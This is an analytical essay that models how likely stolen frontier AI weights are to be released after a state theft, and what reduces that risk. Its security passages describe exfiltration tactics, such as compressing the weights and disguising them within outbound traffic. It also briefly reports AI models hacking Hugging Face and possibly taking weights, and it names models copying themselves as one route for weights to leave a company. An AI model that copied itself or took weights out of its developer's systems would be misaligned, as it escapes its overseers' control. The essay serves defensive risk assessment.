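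Isolating computers from the internet protects less against insiders than against outside hackers. Joshua Schulte copied the CIA's files from inside the agency, and an employee can carry files out on a removable drive. Isolation also tends to weaken as the number of users grows, because each new office that wants the model needs a secure connection, its own copy or an exception to the rules.

A contractor may never have had an isolated network. Its staff exchange files with customers, work remotely and use ordinary office software, as i-Soon's employees did. The contractor took no part in the theft, so the theft is almost no evidence of how secure the contractor is. Better evidence is how well it has protected other secrets and how strictly the state supervises it.

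Security that was adequate at the time of the theft may also become inadequate. Nevo expects AI models to make less-resourced attackers increasingly capable. A gang once in RAND's second category could then do what used to require an attacker in the third or fourth, and the release rate would rise for a holder that left its security unchanged. The holder could use the stolen model to look for flaws in its own systems. OpenAI similarly used its models to work out what the recorder was and where it had come from.

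### File size, encryption and limits on outbound data

NovelAI's and Mistral's models were far smaller than today's frontier models. At two bytes per weight, Miqu's 70 billion weights take up 140 gigabytes, while a model with a trillion weights takes up 2,000 gigabytes. Compressing the weights to half a byte each cuts both sizes to a quarter, usually with some loss of quality.

A large file is only a minor obstacle on a fast connection, but it becomes a serious one if the holder's network hardware lets only a little data out each day. The table assumes that an intruder can copy out 10 gigabytes a day and that the holder has a 2% chance of noticing on each day of copying.

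| Model (illustrative) | File size | Time to copy at one gigabit a second | Time to copy at 10 GB a day | Chance that the holder notices first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion weights, compressed | 35 GB | 5 minutes | 3.5 days | 7% |
| 70 billion weights | 140 GB | 19 minutes | 14 days | 25% |
| One trillion weights, compressed | 500 GB | 67 minutes | 50 days | 64% |
| One trillion weights | 2,000 GB | 4.4 hours | 200 days | 98% |

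In this example, the limit protects the largest file well. But an intruder who compresses the model before copying it has a better than one-in-three chance of finishing, so compression removes much of the protection that size provides.

A popular service also has to let a lot of data out, so a thief with fewer users could guard against this kind of theft better than the developer did. Suppose a developer's models produce a million tokens a second, at about four bytes of text per token. They would send out about 346 gigabytes a day, and an intruder who disguised the weights as 3% of that traffic could extract roughly 10 gigabytes a day. If the thief were a state whose users needed only 10,000 tokens a second, it could cap all outbound data at 3.5 gigabytes a day. An intruder who used the whole allowance would then need about 19 months to extract the full trillion-weight model.

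But the thief could keep the limit in place permanently only if it never transferred the file. Giving a copy to another agency would require an exception, and supplying a dozen contractors would require a regular way to send out terabytes, which a disloyal administrator could also use.

Requests to take down a leaked model may work better for large models than for small ones, because large models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, according to NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency. Takedowns could slow the use of a leaked frontier model, but they would not undo the release.

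Encryption protects a lost drive or a stolen backup as long as the key is stored elsewhere. A thief's copy starts out without that protection, because the thief needs the weights in readable form to use them. The hackers may also have moved the file out of the developer's systems in pieces, through rented servers in several countries. Someone else could take any readable piece they forget to delete, and a complete set left behind would be a usable, unguarded copy.

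The thief can encrypt its own copies after the theft, but hardware that shields the weights while the model runs is harder to arrange. A developer can choose its chips and design a data centre around them, whereas a thief may have to use whatever machines it already has, including rented ones or ones whose chips don't support such shielding. The long-term measures in the *SL5 Standard* are also harder for a thief to arrange. An agency that already has a suitable building could move the model there within days, but a contractor without one can't get one that quickly after receiving a copy.

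Watermarks are easier for a thief to adopt. Mistral had marked the version of its model that became miqu, and a state that stole a model could likewise put a different mark in each copy it handed out. If a copy leaked, the state could tell which recipient had lost it, unless compression or further training had destroyed the mark. The risk of being identified would give a contractor a reason to be careful even when many others had the same model. However, Mistral's mark did not stop the leak at its customer, and a state's marks would not deter a recipient beyond its reach.

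## Estimating the risk for a stolen frontier model

The records of laboratories, smugglers and hackers help in choosing the inputs for an estimate, though they don't directly give a probability for stolen weights. In this example, an intelligence agency steals a frontier model and keeps it to itself for a year. At the start of the second year it gives copies to a state laboratory and a contractor, and at the start of the third a proxy gets one too. The annual release probabilities are invented: 2% for the agency, 3% for the laboratory, 10% for the contractor and 20% for the proxy.

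### Three years after a theft

If the holders are independent, the series formula gives the risk for each year in turn.

| Year | Holders | Chance of a release this year, if none has happened yet | Chance of a release by the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agency | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | Agency, laboratory, contractor | 14.4% | 16.2% |
| 3 | Agency, laboratory, contractor, proxy | 31.6% | 42.6% |

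In the second year, for example, the probability that all three holders keep their copies private is 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.90, or 0.856. The probability of no release over the three years is 0.98 × 0.856 × 0.684, or 0.574, which leaves a 42.6% chance of at least one release.

If the agency had never shared the model, the three-year chance of public release would have been 5.9%. If it had shared the model only with the laboratory, the chance would have been 11.4%. The contractor and the proxy account for three of the eight holder-years but 78% of the accumulated release rate.

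### Which inputs matter most

The next table halves and doubles each probability while leaving the others alone.

| Input | Three-year chance if halved | Three-year chance if doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Agency, 2% | 40.8% | 46.1% |
| Laboratory, 3% | 40.8% | 46.1% |
| Contractor, 10% | 36.1% | 54.7% |
| Proxy, 20% | 35.4% | 57.0% |
| All four together | 23.5% | 70.0% |

An analyst with limited time should therefore study the contractor and the proxy. Even if the agency could never leak the weights, the total risk would fall only to 39.0%.

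The dates of the transfers matter more than any single probability. If every transfer happened a year earlier, the chance of public release within three years would be 59.9%. If they all happened a year later, it would be 17.8%, partly because the proxy wouldn't get its copy until after the three years had ended.

Dependence between the holders' leaks matters less, and it would mostly lower the total risk. The total would be 29.4% if the leaks overlapped as much as possible within each year but the years were independent of each other, and 45.9% if the leaks never overlapped.

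Some of these inputs are better supported than others. For the agency, the record of stolen cyber tools is consistent with a rate of 0.07% to 1.7% a year, depending on how many organisations hold such tools, so 2% is slightly pessimistic. The contractor's 10% has weaker support. i-Soon lost its files once in about eight years of known work for the Chinese government, or roughly 12% a year, but it is famous only because it leaked, and the leak contained no source code. The laboratory's 3% and the proxy's 20% are judgements, though careless groups such as UNC6353 make a high figure for the proxy plausible.

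Evidence about timing is mixed. The Coruna kit had three sets of users within a year, whereas Khan's centrifuge designs took about 12 years to get from the Netherlands to Iran. An analyst who cannot say which pattern stolen weights would follow should give a wide range of totals.

### Forecasts of a first theft

The 42.6% figure assumes that a theft has already happened, whereas most published forecasts are about whether one will. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of very rapid AI progress, reports an anonymous poll of security professionals at AI security workshops. The poll found a strong consensus that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030. In Dean's own scenario, China steals one in early 2027. People who attend such workshops probably worry about theft more than most, but they also know more about it.

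Dean rates a developer as secure against a given level of attacker if it has a 95% chance of defeating an attempt by such attackers to steal the weights in under two months. That standard is demanding for a single attempt, but ten independent attempts would have a 40% chance of at least one success. Dean puts the number of operations by attackers in the fourth of RAND's five categories at over 100 a year worldwide, against targets of every kind.

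Traders on Manifold's play-money market *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of...* put the chance of an announced theft at 41% in May 2026. The question covers cyberattacks on Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic before 2027. Two traders who bet against it estimated 18% and about 25%. One of them pointed out that a "yes" requires a successful attack, the loss of weights and a public announcement, and that companies have a strong incentive to play down a breach. None of the four appears to have announced such a theft. The market price is a poor estimate of the chance of theft because a theft that the developer concealed or never noticed would count as a "no".

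A forecast about AI models stealing weights has a similar problem. In July 2026, unreleased AI models hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts models. In Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July...*, fourteen forecasters gave a 7% chance that someone would confirm before 2027 that the models had taken OpenAI weights with them. The chance that they did take weights must be at least that high, since a theft might not be confirmed in time.

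In 2022, Meta was sharing a language model called OPT-175B with researchers. The 57 forecasters in Metaculus' *Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available* (2022) gave a 1% chance that a leak or hack would make it public by 2023, and none did. LLaMA, another model Meta had given to selected researchers, leaked two months after the question closed. A forecaster who had applied the same 1% to LLaMA would have given a very low probability to a leak that happened.

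These forecasts help estimate the chance that the three-year scenario begins with a theft, but they don't cover what a thief would do with the weights afterwards. If that chance were 20%, a figure invented for illustration, the chance of both a theft and a release within three years of it would be 8.5%.

### Subtracting the risk that existed anyway

Part of a stolen model's risk of release would exist without the theft, because the company might publish the weights itself. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) lists three ways a company's weights could end up on outside computers: an outsider or insider steals them, the model copies itself there, or the company publishes them. Publication is common. In October 2026, Meta released Muse Spark Open, which Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, calls the strongest American-made open model by quite some margin. If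 someone had stolen that model in September, the theft could have brought its release forward by only a few weeks.

Let B be the chance that the weights would become public over the period without the theft, and H the chance that the thief or its recipients release them. If the two are independent, the total chance is 1 − (1 − B)(1 − H). Subtracting B leaves the part that the theft adds:

Added risk = H × (1 − B)

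Suppose the developer has a 3% chance each year of leaking or publishing the model. Over three years, that chance (B) is 8.7%. The theft raises the total chance of public release to 47.6%, an increase of 38.9 percentage points. If the developer instead has a 50% chance of publishing the model within three years, the theft adds only 21.3 points.

This subtraction doesn't account for when the weights are released, so it can miss some of the harm. If the developer is certain to publish the weights at the end of the second year, B is 100% and the subtraction shows no added risk from the theft, even though there is a 16.2% chance that the thief or one of its recipients will release them earlier. At that point, the developer may not have finished testing the model or warned anyone about what it can do.

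B also depends on the developer that was robbed. A company that failed to stop one theft is probably more likely than average to lose a model again, which raises B, but it may improve its security once it learns of the theft, which lowers B. If a second state would have stolen the model anyway, B should include the risk from that state and everyone it would have supplied, because preventing only one of two likely thefts achieves less than the 42.6% figure implies.

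### Why a late release counts for less

Most of the risk in the scenario comes late. As of the day of the theft, the weights have a 2.0% chance of first being released publicly in the first year, a 14.2% chance in the second and a 26.5% chance in the third.

Since a late release is likely to do less harm, an estimate can give it less weight. If the harm halves each year, a release in the first year counts in full, one in the second year counts half and one in the third counts a quarter:

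2.0% + 14.2% ÷ 2 + 26.5% ÷ 4 = 15.7%

The result is the expected harm as a share of the harm that a release in the first year would cause. The chance of a release within three years is still 42.6%. If that chance were spread evenly, with 16.9% in each year, the harm-weighted figure would be 26.8%, so the agency's year of restraint reduces the expected harm considerably, even though the weights later pass to careless holders.

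For a constant release rate λ there is a simpler formula. The chance that no release has happened by time t is exp(−λt), and if harm decays at a rate δ, a release at time t does exp(−δt) times the original harm. Adding up λ × exp(−λt) × exp(−δt) over all future time gives

λ ÷ (λ + δ)

If the harm from a release halves every year, the decay rate δ is ln 2, or 0.693. With a release rate of 0.1 a year, the harm-weighted figure is 0.1 ÷ 0.793, or 12.6%, even though the model is certain to be released eventually. Doubling the release rate to 0.2 raises the figure to 22.4%. Doubling the decay rate instead, with the release rate still at 0.1, lowers it to 6.7%. The formula also gives the chance that the model is released before it becomes obsolete, if both are treated as random events.

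The choice of δ is hard to defend with data. One reference point comes from RAND's study of the know-how behind AI models, which reports that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If harm fell at the same pace, the scenario's 15.7% would become 10.3%. But that trend describes how fast the computing power needed to build an ability falls, which is only an indirect guide to how soon somebody gives the ability away.

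### How soon open-weight models catch up

A more direct guide is the delay before a freely downloadable model matches a closed one. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures the time from the release of the first publicly available closed model with an equal or higher score on one index to the release of the open model's weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, had a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Several earlier open-weight flagship models were two to six months behind when they were released.

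Other measures give longer gaps. The research group Epoch AI finds an average gap of four months since January 2026 on its general index. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a gap of four to six months on tests whose questions are public, but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers may tune their models to public tests, so the longer figure is probably more accurate for work that no test covers.

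If a release did full harm until an open-weight model caught up with the stolen one and no harm afterwards, only the chance of a release before that date would matter. In the scenario, that chance depends heavily on how long after the theft the open-weight model catches up, which is the delay shown in the table.

| Time until an open-weight model catches up | Chance of a release before then |
|---|---|
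| 3 months | 0.5% |
| 6 months | 1.0% |
| 12 months | 2.0% |
| 18 months | 9.4% |
| 24 months | 16.2% |
| 36 months | 42.6% |

With a gap of less than a year, the model would lose its advantage before the contractor and the proxy received their copies. By this estimate, the current gap makes the later release of a stolen model a minor problem, unless the thief shares it immediately.

This estimate doesn't work for unreleased models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop*, citing more than two dozen sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that people inside and outside the companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. A thief who can choose would prefer to steal one of these more powerful models.

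If such a model is a year ahead of the best public one, and open-weight models stay three months behind the public frontier, the stolen model would stay ahead of open-weight models for 15 months. The chance of a release in that time would be 5.7%, about eleven times the chance for a three-month gap. If companies did stop releasing their best models, competitors could no longer study or distil them, and the gap might widen further.

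Forecasts of when open models will catch up are also very uncertain. In April 2026, the forecasting team Sentinel estimated when an open model would match Mythos, which Anthropic had unveiled that month. The average estimate was 15 December 2026, but the 90% range ran from May 2026 to May 2028, or about one to 25 months after the unveiling. If the scenario's agency had stolen Mythos on the day of its unveiling, the chance of a release before an open model caught up would range from 0.2% to 18.8%.

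A small gap between a stolen model and the best open-weight models may not last. More than 50 companies signed an open letter in July 2026 arguing that open-weight models are essential to American leadership in AI, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*. But China is considering limits on exporting its best models. If the leading publishers of open weights stopped releasing them, a model stolen today could stay ahead of every downloadable model for years.

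### Abilities that stay dangerous

Some people would reject this discounting altogether, because a model that can help someone make a virus or break into a hospital's computers can still do so after a better model appears. Second-rate models can already be dangerous. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* described how the open-weight GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the fixes. The exploits covered six Firefox releases and cost roughly $1,000 each.

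The objection is right that the ability is dangerous, but the estimate covers only the harm that one leak adds. Once anyone can download GLM 5.3, leaking another model with the same ability gives criminals little they don't already have. The leaked model adds much harm only if it is better at something, cheaper to run or easier to misuse.

That condition is easier to meet than overall rankings suggest. A stolen model may still lead open models in one dangerous field long after they have passed it on average, as the wider gap in hacking shows. Publishers of open models can also remove dangerous material from the training data, while the developer of a closed model may have kept it and relied on safeguards that a thief can strip out. Analysts should therefore measure the gap separately for each ability that could do serious harm.

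The discount can allow for harm that persists. If 50% of a release's harm fades by half each year and the rest never fades, the scenario's harm-weighted figure is 29.2%, midway between 15.7% and 42.6%. The full 42.6% applies to an ability that no open-weight model acquires and nobody prepares for.

### What could lower the total, and who could do it

The table compares several changes to the scenario. The last column again assumes that harm halves each year. Some changes are harder to make than others, so the table does not show which one gives the best return on effort.

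| Change | Who controls it | Three-year chance | Harm-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 42.6% | 15.7% |
| Theft becomes half as likely | Developer and its government | 21.3% | 7.8% |
| Proxy never gets a copy | Thief, unless the proxy steals one | 28.3% | 12.1% |
| Neither contractor nor proxy gets a copy | Thief, unless they steal one | 11.4% | 5.6% |
| Every transfer happens a year later | Thief | 17.8% | 6.4% |
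| Proxy halves its risk | Proxy, perhaps its state sponsor | 35.4% | 13.9% |
| Contractor halves its risk | Contractor and its customers | 36.1% | 12.9% |
| Harm halves every six months | Defenders | 42.6% | 7.2% |

The figures for a less likely theft are averages over the cases in which a theft would otherwise have happened. In half of those cases no copy is stolen, so the risk from the thief and its recipients is zero.

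Discounting reverses the ranking of the two weakest holders, the proxy and the contractor. Halving the proxy's risk lowers the chance of a release slightly more than halving the contractor's, but halving the contractor's risk prevents more discounted harm because the contractor has the model a year earlier.

Preventing the first theft is the only option the developer largely controls, and it also stops the thief from using the model in private. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some developers commit to protecting weights against crime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that participants in a January 2026 workshop thought many laboratories still ran their security more like a university or a start-up.

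Closing that gap may depend more on cost and convenience than on science. The talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* calls the problem quite solvable because it requires no fundamental discovery. Dean thinks the main difficulty in stopping crime syndicates and insiders is restricting the fast internet connections out of data centres. He assumes that about 1,000 employees at a leading American company worked with the weights in late 2024, and he expected companies to keep access broad for a while because it helped research. Mills reports that Anthropic delayed training a recent model to allow for more security.

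Private companies would probably need help to defend against the best state hackers. Respondents to Dean's workshop polls largely agreed that reaching the highest of RAND's security levels would require government help, and Dean estimates that a top-priority effort would take about a year to get there from the third level. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* argues for such help, partly because stolen models could help Chinese hackers find unknown flaws and speed up China's AI research.

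A developer that cannot prevent a theft may still gain by delaying it, because each extra month gives open-weight models time to catch up and defenders time to prepare. A failed attempt may also help. Banerjee expects developers to tighten security after an attack, though he would not be surprised if attackers got many chances.

After the theft, the largest reductions in risk depend on the thief, which can refuse or delay transfers, or let others query the model instead of giving them the weights. The developer's government can press the thief to do this once it learns of the theft. Dean expects the American government to find out within a month in his scenario. If detection took two years, the laboratory and the contractor would already have had their copies for a year.

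Outsiders can do little about the proxy's security once it has the file. Refusing the proxy a copy also reduces the risk of public release about twice as much as halving the chance that it leaks the file.

Defenders can act without knowing who has the weights. Software makers can shorten the time between writing a fix and delivering it, which would have removed most of the value of GLM 5.3's Firefox exploits. In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about a world in which AI lets many non-experts synthesise influenza. The experts predicted that the risk of a human-caused epidemic would return almost to its baseline if frontier models had closed weights and protection against misuse, and if DNA synthesis companies screened their customers and orders. A leak would remove the first protection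 for that model, but the screening would still work.

There may be little time to build defences. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI capable of crippling governments and businesses was close. "The timeline is not years, it is months," the alliance said, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Defences that take five years to build would do little about a model stolen this winter.

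Prevention and defence work at different stages, so their effects multiply. If developers made the theft half as likely and defenders made the harm fade twice as fast, the harm-weighted figure would drop from 15.7% to 3.6%, without the thief's cooperation.
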